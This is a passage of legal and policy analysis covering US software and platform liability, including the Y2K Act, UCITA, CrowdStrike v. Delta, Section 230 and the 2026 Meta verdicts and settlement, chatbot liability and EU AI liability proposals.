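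In 2000 Washington State's supreme court enforced a software licence that limited a customer's damages to the fees it had paid. The customer, a construction company called M.A. Mortenson, had used Timberline Software's program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The court enforced the licence even though Timberline had already heard about the problem from other customers and sent some of them a newer version.

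### Financial loss, and whether code is a product

The economic loss rule usually prevents a customer with a bad contract from suing in tort instead when the only harm is financial. In 1986 the US Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, reasoning that buyers and sellers can divide that kind of risk by contract. State courts have similar rules, with different exceptions.

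Many courts also reject negligence claims from people who lost only money and had no contract with the defendant. They worry that one mistake could produce endless claims. If a bank's software fails for a day, the bank loses business, its customers miss payments, and the people they owe may lose money too. The bargaining argument doesn't apply to those creditors, who never had a chance to negotiate with the software maker.

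Neither version of the rule protects a company whose software physically injures someone. A hospital can agree to cap what it recovers for its own losses from a faulty drug pump, but it cannot waive its patients' claims. The patients may still have trouble using product liability law, because courts disagree about whether code on its own is a product.

In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, plus other things distributed and used in a similar enough way. In 2020 another appeals court ruled that an algorithm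 New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial was not a product.

Product liability law is easier to apply to software inside a machine, because the machine is plainly a product. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a Toyota crash that killed one woman and injured another, after the plaintiffs' expert blamed the software controlling the throttle. The European Union's revised directive names software as a product, while American courts are still deciding whether it is one, most recently in suits over chatbots.

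### The Y2K Act, 1999

Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Some forecasters estimated that the resulting lawsuits could cost as much as $1 trillion. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and technology trade groups asked Congress to limit liability before any large failure had happened. Injury lawyers and consumer groups opposed the limits.

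On 27 April 1999 senators proposed a substitute bill, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), with sections on punitive damages, proportionate liability and notice before a lawsuit. The *Y2K Act* (U.S. Congress, 1999) contains those three sections in the same order. President Clinton had threatened a veto, and negotiators narrowed the bill, in particular by limiting the cap on punitive damages to small defendants. The final version passed the House 404 to 24 and the Senate 81 to 18.

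The Y2K legislation required a customer to give a vendor 30 days' notice before suing, and to wait 60 more if the vendor agreed to attempt a repair. Each defendant generally paid only its own share of the damages. Customers could not recover more for breach of contract than the contract or existing law allowed. FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily* explains that they could seldom recover lost profits in tort unless the tort was intentional. Punitive damages against small companies and individuals of modest means could not exceed $250,000 or three times the compensatory damages, whichever was less.

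The Y2K Act did not cover claims for death or personal injury, claims under the securities laws, or government enforcement, according to FindLaw's *White House Signs Y2K Act Limiting Liability*. It covered only failures that occurred before 1 January 2003.

Most states' courts already applied rules similar to the act's provisions on contracts and financial loss. The act made those rules more certain and added the waiting period and the limits on shared liability. Computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, so there was little litigation to judge the act's effect by. Three years after the general product liability bill had failed, the act's passage showed that a technology lobby could win quickly by asking for a narrow law with an expiry date.

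### The campaign for UCITA

Software companies wanted a permanent law, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which was a model statute on software contracts. The American Law Institute and a national conference of commissioners who draft model state laws first wrote it together as a proposed addition to the Uniform Commercial Code. The institute withdrew in 1999 amid criticism of the draft, and the commissioners approved UCITA alone that July.

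UCITA would have confirmed that vendors could bind customers to terms shown only after payment, provided customers could return the software for a refund. It also supported disclaimers and damages caps, and the original text let a vendor disable a customer's software remotely in some disputes. Microsoft, America Online and the industry's trade associations backed it. Maryland and Virginia, where America Online had its headquarters, adopted it in 2000.

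The opposition was much better organised than Olson's theory predicts for people who each stood to lose a little. About two dozen state attorneys general objected that the act would weaken consumer protection. Librarians feared that licences would override the parts of copyright law that let them lend and preserve material. Insurers and other large companies that bought a lot of software also opposed the act, because they did not want suppliers to be able to switch it off. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that applied UCITA by choosing another state's law. The commissioners stopped promoting the act in 2003, after failing to win the American Bar Association's endorsement.

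UCITA had some influence even in states that never adopted it. Washington was one of them, yet its supreme court cited the act in support of its reasoning when it enforced Timberline's licence in 2000. Software companies failed to get the act passed in 48 states but still got much of what they wanted from judges.

The American Law Institute returned to the subject in 2009 with principles for courts. Under one of them, a company that charges for software is treated as promising that the software has no serious hidden defects the company knows about, and it cannot disclaim that promise. Such a rule might have helped Mortenson. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually on opposite sides, jointly asked the institute to delay approving the principles, but it approved them anyway. The principles are not binding, and courts have made little use of them.

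### The 2023 proposal to make software makers liable

In 2020 a commission that Congress had set up to study cyberattacks recommended making software companies liable for damage from flaws they knew about and had not fixed. The Biden administration took up a broader version in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which sought to shift liability onto companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software" (quoted in Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy*).

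The Biden administration asked for a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and would set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that followed recognised secure development practices would get a safe harbor. The proposal targeted the source of the industry's protection, because a duty of care does little for a customer who has waived it by contract. But it required legislation, as the law firm Sidley noted in *Biden Administration Announces National Cybersecurity Strategy*, and Republicans had just taken control of the House.

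Industry groups generally welcomed the strategy but were wary of this part. Opponents of software liability argue that all complex programs contain bugs, that criminals cause the damage, and that customers often fail to install fixes. The last two are reasonable arguments for dividing the loss, but weaker ones for freeing a vendor from responsibility for careless testing. The proposed safe harbor already addressed some of the first. The White House consulted legal scholars in 2024 but never sent Congress a bill, so the industry did not have to defeat one.

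The Trump administration has since dropped the 2023 strategy's attempt to shift liability to developers. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, lists this among the ways the new strategy of March 2026 departs from the earlier one. *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes how the administration has also reversed stricter security requirements for companies that sell software to the government. The government could have imposed those requirements through its purchasing, without a new liability law.

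The 2026 strategy promises to "address liability", but the promise is in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation, which suggests it means relief for businesses. Cybersecurity Dive reports that businesses' biggest cybersecurity request of the administration was less regulation. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law making software companies liable for insecure products.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

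The largest test of these rules began on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. The update required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have used, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but more than eight million computers had already failed, and many had to be repaired by hand.

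Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting 1.3 million customers, and had to reset 40,000 servers. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court that October, claiming more than $500 million in losses. Gizmodo cites $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. American and United were almost back to normal within three days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slower recovery on its old systems and its refusal of help.

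Delta's June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike capped damages and excluded indirect and consequential losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told the trade publication CRN that the contract would limit any award to "single-digit millions", according to *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. No judge has adopted that figure. If he is right, Delta could recover less than 2% of what it says it lost.

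CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Delta was using tort law to escape the contract. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on 16 May 2025.

| Delta's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gross negligence in testing and releasing the update | Can proceed |
| Computer trespass, because Delta had opted out of automatic updates | Can proceed |
| Fraud, over a promise not to create an "unauthorized back door" | Can proceed in a narrower form |
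| Fraud, over statements made before the 2022 contract | Dismissed |
| Strict product liability | Withdrawn by Delta |
| Breach of Georgia's consumer protection law | Withdrawn by Delta |

Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She described both companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The headline overstates the ruling, since Delta had withdrawn two of the claims. Georgia judges can dismiss a complaint at this stage only if they are certain it could not succeed, so Delta still has to prove the claims that survived.

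The gross negligence claim matters most to how much Delta can recover. Georgia courts generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, which state law defines as the absence of even slight care. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) quotes the judge relying on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer first. If Delta can prove gross negligence, it has a good argument that the contract's liability cap should not apply. If it proves only ordinary negligence, the contract will probably decide how much it recovers.

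Passengers fared worse, although they had signed no contract with CrowdStrike. Some sued for negligence and public nuisance in a federal court in Texas, which dismissed their claims in June 2025. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the court found the claims barred by the Airline Deregulation Act, which preempts state-law claims related to airline services. Congress passed the act in 1978 to free airlines from federal control of fares and routes, but in this case it protected a software company. An appeals court upheld the decision on 20 May 2026. Delta's case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, according to CrowdStrike's financial report for the quarter ending in April 2026.

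Some customers may have been paid without a court judgment. CrowdStrike says it has offered settlements to certain customers, in amounts too small to matter to its accounts and covered by its insurance. In July 2026 a cyber insurer told a federal court that third parties had already fully compensated United, as Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports. The insurer had an interest in making this claim because it was trying to avoid paying United.

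CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage and related matters, as listed in its annual and quarterly reports, add up to about $196 million by April 2026, after insurance. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The $196 million includes the cost of CrowdStrike's own lawyers, so victims received less than that from the company.

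Such a gap can weaken a vendor's incentive to take precautions. To take an invented example, suppose an outage would cost a vendor's customers $5 billion, and their contracts would let them recover only $200 million. Releasing updates in stages would cost the vendor $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of an outage from 2% to 1%. That would save the customers an expected $50 million a year in losses but save the vendor only $2 million in damages. The vendor will pay for staged releases only if it expects an outage to cost it at least $1.8 billion in other ways, mainly through lost customers.

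CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages after the outage, so liability is not the only thing that makes a vendor careful. But CRN found that the damage to CrowdStrike's business appeared minimal, and Delta kept using Falcon while suing over the outage. Changing security software across a large airline is expensive and risky, which makes a customer's threat to leave less credible.

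### How much the lobbying mattered

Lobbying explains less of the software industry's position than it does for nuclear power or guns. The commercial code that permits disclaimers and the main decisions on financial loss came before the industry's lobbying, and judges and legal scholars wrote them with goods such as trucks and turbines in mind. If the industry's campaign for UCITA had been decisive, customers in Virginia and Maryland, which adopted it, should be much worse off than customers elsewhere. I know of no evidence that they are, and courts in states that rejected UCITA regularly enforce the same kinds of terms.

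Software companies shaped their liability through the licences they wrote. When nearly every vendor offers similar terms, a customer cannot avoid them by buying from a competitor, and each customer has little reason to pay a lawyer to negotiate over a remote risk. Even Delta, an airline large enough to bargain, accepted a cap far below its eventual loss. The companies needed a legislature only to make these terms more certain. After 2023 they needed it only to do nothing, which is much easier to obtain than a new liability shield.

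AI developers that sell to businesses can, like other software makers, disclaim warranties and cap damages in their contracts. The economic loss rule also makes it hard for customers to sue over lost money outside the contract. These rules give developers much less protection when an AI system injures someone, or damages the property of a person who never accepted the terms. Developers that want equally reliable protection from those claims would have to ask a legislature for it.

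## Immunity for online platforms, 1995 to 2026

Software companies limit their liability mainly through contracts. Online platforms have had stronger protection since 1996 under Section 230 of the Communications Act, a federal law that blocks most lawsuits over what their users post. For 25 years, few plaintiffs overcame this protection. Then in August 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay state governments up to about $18 billion to settle claims over harm to young users.

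### Two rulings that punished moderation

Under American defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is responsible for a libel it prints as though it had written it, while a distributor such as a shop that sells the newspaper is responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel. Early online services acted partly as publishers and partly as distributors, so it was unclear which rule applied to them.

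CompuServe carried a newsletter called *Rumorville*, which an outside firm wrote and uploaded. The developers of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe over remarks it contained about them. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared the service to a newsstand and held that it was not liable, because CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared and had no reason to know about the remarks.

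Prodigy, a rival, advertised itself as a service for families. It had rules on content, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its financial board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million, and in May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy's control over content had made it a publisher. (Two of Stratton Oakmont's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

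Prodigy's users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far more than its staff could read. Under the two rulings, a service that deleted some messages could be held liable for every libel it missed, while one that deleted nothing had the same protection as CompuServe. The Prodigy decision did not bind other courts, but it gave other services a reason not to moderate.

### What Congress enacted in 1996

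Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a bill to reverse the Prodigy ruling. Online services supported it, but their more urgent worry was Senator James Exon's plan to make it a crime to send indecent material to children online, which the Senate had approved 84 to 16 in June 1995. A coalition of online services and civil-liberties groups argued that filters and parental controls would work better than prosecutions, and the Cox-Wyden bill offered Congress a way to encourage those tools.

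The House passed the Cox-Wyden bill, which protected online services from liability, by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995. Congress enacted it in February 1996 together with a plan to make online indecency a crime. The following year the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions for violating free speech, so the services kept their protection and escaped most of the new criminal liability.

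Section 230 has two main parts. The first bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A newspaper's website is responsible for its own articles, for example, but not for readers' comments. The second part protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Section 230's protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or certain privacy laws.

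Congress could have undone the Prodigy ruling by stating only that moderation doesn't turn a distributor into a publisher. Section 230, which almost nobody opposed, gave services broader protection and required nothing in return. Cox and Wyden hoped that services would moderate more once it was safe to do so, but a service that never removed anything got the same protection.

### How the courts widened it

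The text of Section 230 left open whether a service could still be liable as a distributor after someone told it about a harmful post. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and told buyers to call Ken at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement, but more appeared. Zeran sued, arguing that AOL had been negligent after he told it what was happening.

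In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected Zeran's claim. Judge Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after it had notice. He also argued that if every complaint created a risk of liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false, and would have a reason to avoid looking for harmful posts themselves. Other federal appeals courts generally followed the decision.

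The ruling put online services in a better position than newsstands. CompuServe might have lost in 1991 had it known about the libel, but after *Zeran* a service that ignored a justified complaint was no more liable than one that acted within the hour. Wilkinson's worry about false complaints was reasonable, but his solution also removed the incentive to act on true ones. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2020 that courts had read protections into Section 230 that its text may not contain.

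Congress and the European Union both tried a middle course soon afterwards.

| Law | Kinds of claim | What a service that hosts the material must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Most civil claims and state crimes | Nothing |
| US copyright law (1998) | Copyright | Remove material promptly after a valid notice, and ban repeat infringers |
| EU e-commerce directive (2000) | Illegal content of most kinds, including libel and copyright | Act promptly once it knows about the illegal content |

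The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, gives online services a safe harbor. If a service removes material over a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can object. The service can then restore the material after ten to fourteen working days unless the copyright owner goes to court. The European directive left the details of such procedures to member states but barred them from making services monitor everything their users posted. The EU kept this basic arrangement when it updated its rules in 2022.

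Large platforms grew under both conditional systems, so unconditional immunity was probably not necessary for the industry to exist. But Wilkinson's fear was partly right, because people have used false copyright notices to suppress criticism. Who took part in the bargaining seems to explain the difference between the two American laws better than any theory about the internet. Film studios and record companies were organised and had a great deal to lose, so they bargained for conditions, while people who might one day suffer harassment had no trade association to bargain for them.

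### Defending the immunity

For its first two decades, Section 230 needed little defending. As platforms grew richer and less popular, they spent more on lobbying. Facebook's federal lobbying spending rose from about $200,000 in 2009 to $19.7 million in 2020, the most of any company that year. Those totals include lobbying on privacy, competition and tax, so they don't show how much the company spent on Section 230.

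The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is better evidence that the industry requested something specific. A clause in the agreement, which took effect in July 2020, requires each country to give online services an immunity similar to Section 230's. Technology trade groups had supported the clause, but leaders of both parties on the House committee responsible for Section 230 had objected to it, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker, tried to have it removed. Congress can still change Section 230, but repealing it could breach the agreement, which gives the industry another argument against repeal.

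In December 2020 President Donald Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, but both chambers of Congress overrode him and the immunity remained. Democrats mostly wanted platforms to remove more content and Republicans mostly wanted them to remove less, so no replacement had majority support even though a majority opposed the law.

By then the largest companies were more willing than smaller ones to accept conditions on their immunity. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that platforms should keep their immunity only if they had systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems and thousands of moderators, while a new competitor would have had to build the systems and hire the moderators. Peltzman described this kind of advantage for large firms.

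### The sex-trafficking exception, 2018

Congress has made only one substantial exception to Section 230, and it did so after the largest platforms had stopped resisting. Backpage, a classified advertising site, earned most of its money from sex ads, and some of the people advertised were children. Three of them sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their claims even if Backpage had designed its site to help traffickers. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had been deleting words that suggested a child was for sale and publishing the rest of the ad.

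Technology trade groups at first opposed a bill to let trafficking victims sue online platforms, warning that it would expose honest companies to endless claims. The Internet Association, which represented Facebook, Google and other companies, endorsed the bill in November 2017, after senators narrowed the definition of helping a trafficker to knowing conduct. Facebook was then under pressure over Russian interference in the 2016 election. The House passed the law, known as FOSTA, by 388 votes to 25, and the Senate passed it by 97 to 2, with Wyden voting against it.

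FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also allowed states to prosecute some trafficking offences and let victims bring federal civil claims against sites that had broken the trafficking law.

FOSTA's effects came quickly, but mostly outside the courts. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate vote, and other sites removed forums where sex workers warned each other about violent clients. The government used older laws to seize Backpage five days before Trump signed FOSTA, so the effects of the seizure and the new law are hard to separate. Advertising for sex fell sharply and then partly recovered on other sites.

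The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case in almost three years, and that no court had yet awarded a victim damages under the new provisions on civil claims. Prosecutors had found racketeering and money-laundering laws sufficient. The office also found that platforms had moved abroad, where American police had more trouble getting evidence.

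Evidence about safety is weaker. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, about a third of online respondents reported more violence from clients after FOSTA, but the group had recruited them through its own networks. Earlier work by the economist Scott Cunningham and colleagues linked the opening of Craigslist's erotic services section in a city to a fall of at least 10% in killings of women. That effect is suspiciously large, because sex workers make up a small share of female murder victims. Still, there is little sign that FOSTA reduced trafficking. There is much more evidence that cautious sites dropped lawful material to avoid risk, as Wilkinson had predicted in *Zeran*.

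### Suing over the design

Section 230 usually blocks claims that depend on what a user posted. Plaintiffs made more progress with claims about how a company built its service, because they could argue that these claims held the company responsible for its own conduct.

Claims that a platform was defectively designed failed at first. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on Grindr, a dating app, to send more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no way to stop this. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected his claims because they still depended on the content of the fake profiles.

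In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), however, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 did not protect Snap. Snapchat offered a filter that printed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin, one of whom had opened the filter, died when their car left the road after reaching 123 miles an hour. Two families sued. The court reasoned that Snap could have met its duty by removing the filter or the rewards, without changing anything its users posted.

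A speed filter is an easy case because the danger did not come from anyone's message. Recommendation systems are harder. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a choking "challenge" that the app recommended to her. The court held that choosing videos for her was TikTok's own expression. In 2025 the appeals court that had decided *Zeran* disagreed. In a case about racist material on Facebook, it held that arranging other people's content is part of publishing it. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in 2023 but decided the case before it on other grounds.

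Thousands of families, school districts and states used the design argument against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, claiming that the companies' apps addicted children. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, assessed the alleged defects one by one. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and poor age checks, but ruled that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits, because fixing those would require the platforms to publish less.

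### The verdicts of 2026

The first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a Californian woman known in court as K.G.M. Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at about nine, and that she blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

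Judge Carolyn Kuhl had already dismissed the strict product liability claims in these cases, so the jury could hold the companies liable only if it found them at fault. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube required the jury to decide whether the company was negligent in the "design or operation" of the service and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to both questions. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). That makes Meta's share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million.

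Kuhl refused a new trial in June. She had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, and she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Meta replied that the theory improperly bypassed Section 230 and the right to free speech. Both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

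Critics of the verdict share Meta's view of the law. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions as design defects, "effectively gutting Section 230 without anyone having to repeal it". They have a point, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if it shows them something, so the harm from scrolling can't be entirely separate from the content. But a company can send fewer notifications at night without evaluating any posts, so a duty to do that is difficult to describe as a publisher's duty.

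On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled young people about the dangers of its apps. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury counted 75,000 violations and set the highest penalty, $5,000, for each, for a total of $375 million. In August the judge held that the apps were also a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treating young people. The state had wanted a fifteen-year programme, but the judge allowed five years, and reduced the total because other platforms shared responsibility.

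The judge held that Section 230 gave Meta no immunity, because the state's claim concerned features rather than posts. But the judge declined to order Meta to change infinite scroll or automatic video play. Those features directly affect how content appears, so an order might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment, and it would put Meta at a disadvantage against companies that were not in court. A platform may therefore have to pay for the results of a feature that a court is reluctant to make it remove. This makes some economic sense, because damages let the company decide whether the feature is worth its cost. PBS reports that the safeguards the judge did order apply only in New Mexico and that Meta will appeal.

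A Florida boy whose case was to be the second trial in Los Angeles settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta in July without payment, according to the Daily Journal. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta settled the first school district case in May, before it went to trial.

### Meta's settlement with the states

A larger trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, in a case brought by four states. It ended on 26 August, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved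 the main agreement the same day.

Part of the money and some of the restrictions depend on Meta's competitors. The table combines the terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) with Bansal and Hendrix's account in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

| Term of the main agreement | Whatever competitors do | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent terms |
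|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payments | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limits. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from users under 18, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed without algorithmic personalisation. It can keep infinite scroll. Meta has a year to show that it can distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, but its recommendations are not binding, and the public is unlikely to see its reports.

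The condition about competitors gives the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue TikTok, YouTube and Snap. It also benefits Meta, which would otherwise lose teenagers' time to apps without limits. On the day it settled with the states, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join. Meta helped to write the settlement's terms, and Kelly Stonelake, a former employee who became a critic, told Bansal and Hendrix that those terms could become something close to a national standard.

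Some of the terms probably go beyond what a court could have ordered. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 stopped injured users from demanding default time limits, but the settlement includes them. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports the objection that the states obtained through a settlement what the Constitution would have prevented them from imposing. Legislators in other states could not count on courts to uphold a statute that copied the terms.

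Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to PBS, so the $17.1 billion settlement equals only about a month's revenue, and California's announcement says the payments run over ten years. The changes to the apps may cost Meta more than the payments if teenagers use the apps less. Like the 1998 tobacco settlement, this one ends the states' claims but not those of individuals. It also leaves school districts' claims in place.

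The settlement was only partly due to the design argument. The states also accused Meta of deceiving the public and of collecting data from children under 13. Those claims concern Meta's own statements and actions, which Section 230 was never meant to protect. The $375 million penalty in New Mexico was also for misleading people.

| Date | Event | Years since the grant |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Congress grants the immunity | 0 |
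| November 1997 | *Zeran* extends it to services that ignore complaints | 1 |
| April 2018 | FOSTA creates an exception for sex trafficking | 22 |
| May 2021 | *Lemmon* lets a design claim proceed | 25 |
| March 2026 | Juries order Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million, and Meta $375 million | 30 |
| August 2026 | Meta agrees to pay the states up to about $18 billion | 30 |

Platforms had paid large sums before, including Facebook's $5 billion privacy penalty in 2019, but not for the kinds of injuries that Section 230 had kept out of court. The delay was so long partly because judges usually dismissed these cases before the companies had to hand over internal documents. Without those documents, plaintiffs could not easily show that a company knew its design was harmful, and claims rarely survived without such evidence. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, helped to overcome this problem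 by leaking thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021.

### Whether it covers text that a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects a service only from responsibility for information that somebody else provided. The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose protection by contributing to it. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this definition to Roommates.com, which required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. The court found that the site had helped to develop the answers that allegedly broke housing law, even though users chose them.

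On an ordinary reading, an AI company at least partly creates what its chatbot writes, because it trained the model and no other person composed the text. Cox and Wyden have both said that their law does not cover such text. During Supreme Court arguments in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poems or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected, though he was only assuming the point. *Anderson* strengthens the argument, because if choosing someone else's video is the platform's own expression, writing a new paragraph surely is too.

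The opposite argument is that a model's output derives from training data that other people wrote and a prompt that the user chose. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites, and a chatbot can resemble one. Immunity may therefore cover some of a chatbot's statements but not others. If a user asks about a restaurant and the chatbot copies a review that accuses the owner of fraud, the developer has a fair claim to immunity. If the chatbot summarises ten reviews and changes "slow" to "dishonest", the claim is much weaker. If the chatbot invents the accusation, there is nobody else to hold responsible.

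Early cases did not resolve whether Section 230 covers chatbot output, partly because defendants chose other arguments. OpenAI defeated a radio host's libel suit in Georgia in 2025 without relying on Section 230, and Character.AI invoked free speech when a mother sued over her son's death. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. The New Mexico judgment of August 2026 prohibits Meta from letting its chatbots have romantic or sexual conversations with users under 18. It rejected Meta's claim of immunity for the platform's features as a whole, without separately analysing who provides a chatbot's words.

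A social network that merely hosts a user's AI-written post probably keeps its protection because the user provided the post, even if the company that made the AI tool is not protected. If one company runs both the network and the tool, a court would have to decide which role the claim concerns.

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to remove the immunity for claims involving generative AI. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill's wording was broad enough to affect more than chatbots. For example, a platform that used AI to translate a user's libellous post might have lost its immunity for the libel, even though the user wrote it.

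## The European Union's AI liability proposals, 2017 to 2026

The European Union considered two liability laws for AI and adopted one. The Product Liability Directive of October 2024 makes software companies strictly liable when a defective program injures someone. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue anyone whose carelessness with AI had harmed them, but the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025. A directive tells the 27 member states what their national laws must achieve. The Commission proposes it, and it passes only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text.

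### Parliament's requests, 2017 and 2020

In February 2017 Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask the Commission for rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. It suggested considering strict liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed that idea in an open letter the next year. A robot owns nothing, so making it liable would leave victims with a defendant that could not pay and give its maker less reason to be careful. Parliament had dropped the idea by 2020.

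Parliament's resolution of October 2020, written by the centre-right German member Axel Voss, passed by 626 votes to 25. It was more specific, and included a draft law that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems could have escaped liability by proving that they had taken care.

The draft also capped damages. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for deaths and injuries caused by one operation of a high-risk system, and at most €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. If an AI-controlled crane killed ten people, their families would have shared the €2 million. One victim's damages would seldom have reached the cap, but it would have removed most of an operator's liability for a disaster.

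### What the Commission proposed in 2022

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed both directives as a package. The AI Liability Directive was much milder than Parliament's draft, because claimants would still have had to show fault. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an updated version of the text, describes this approach as a "minimally invasive" first stage. Stricter rules could follow if that stage did not work.

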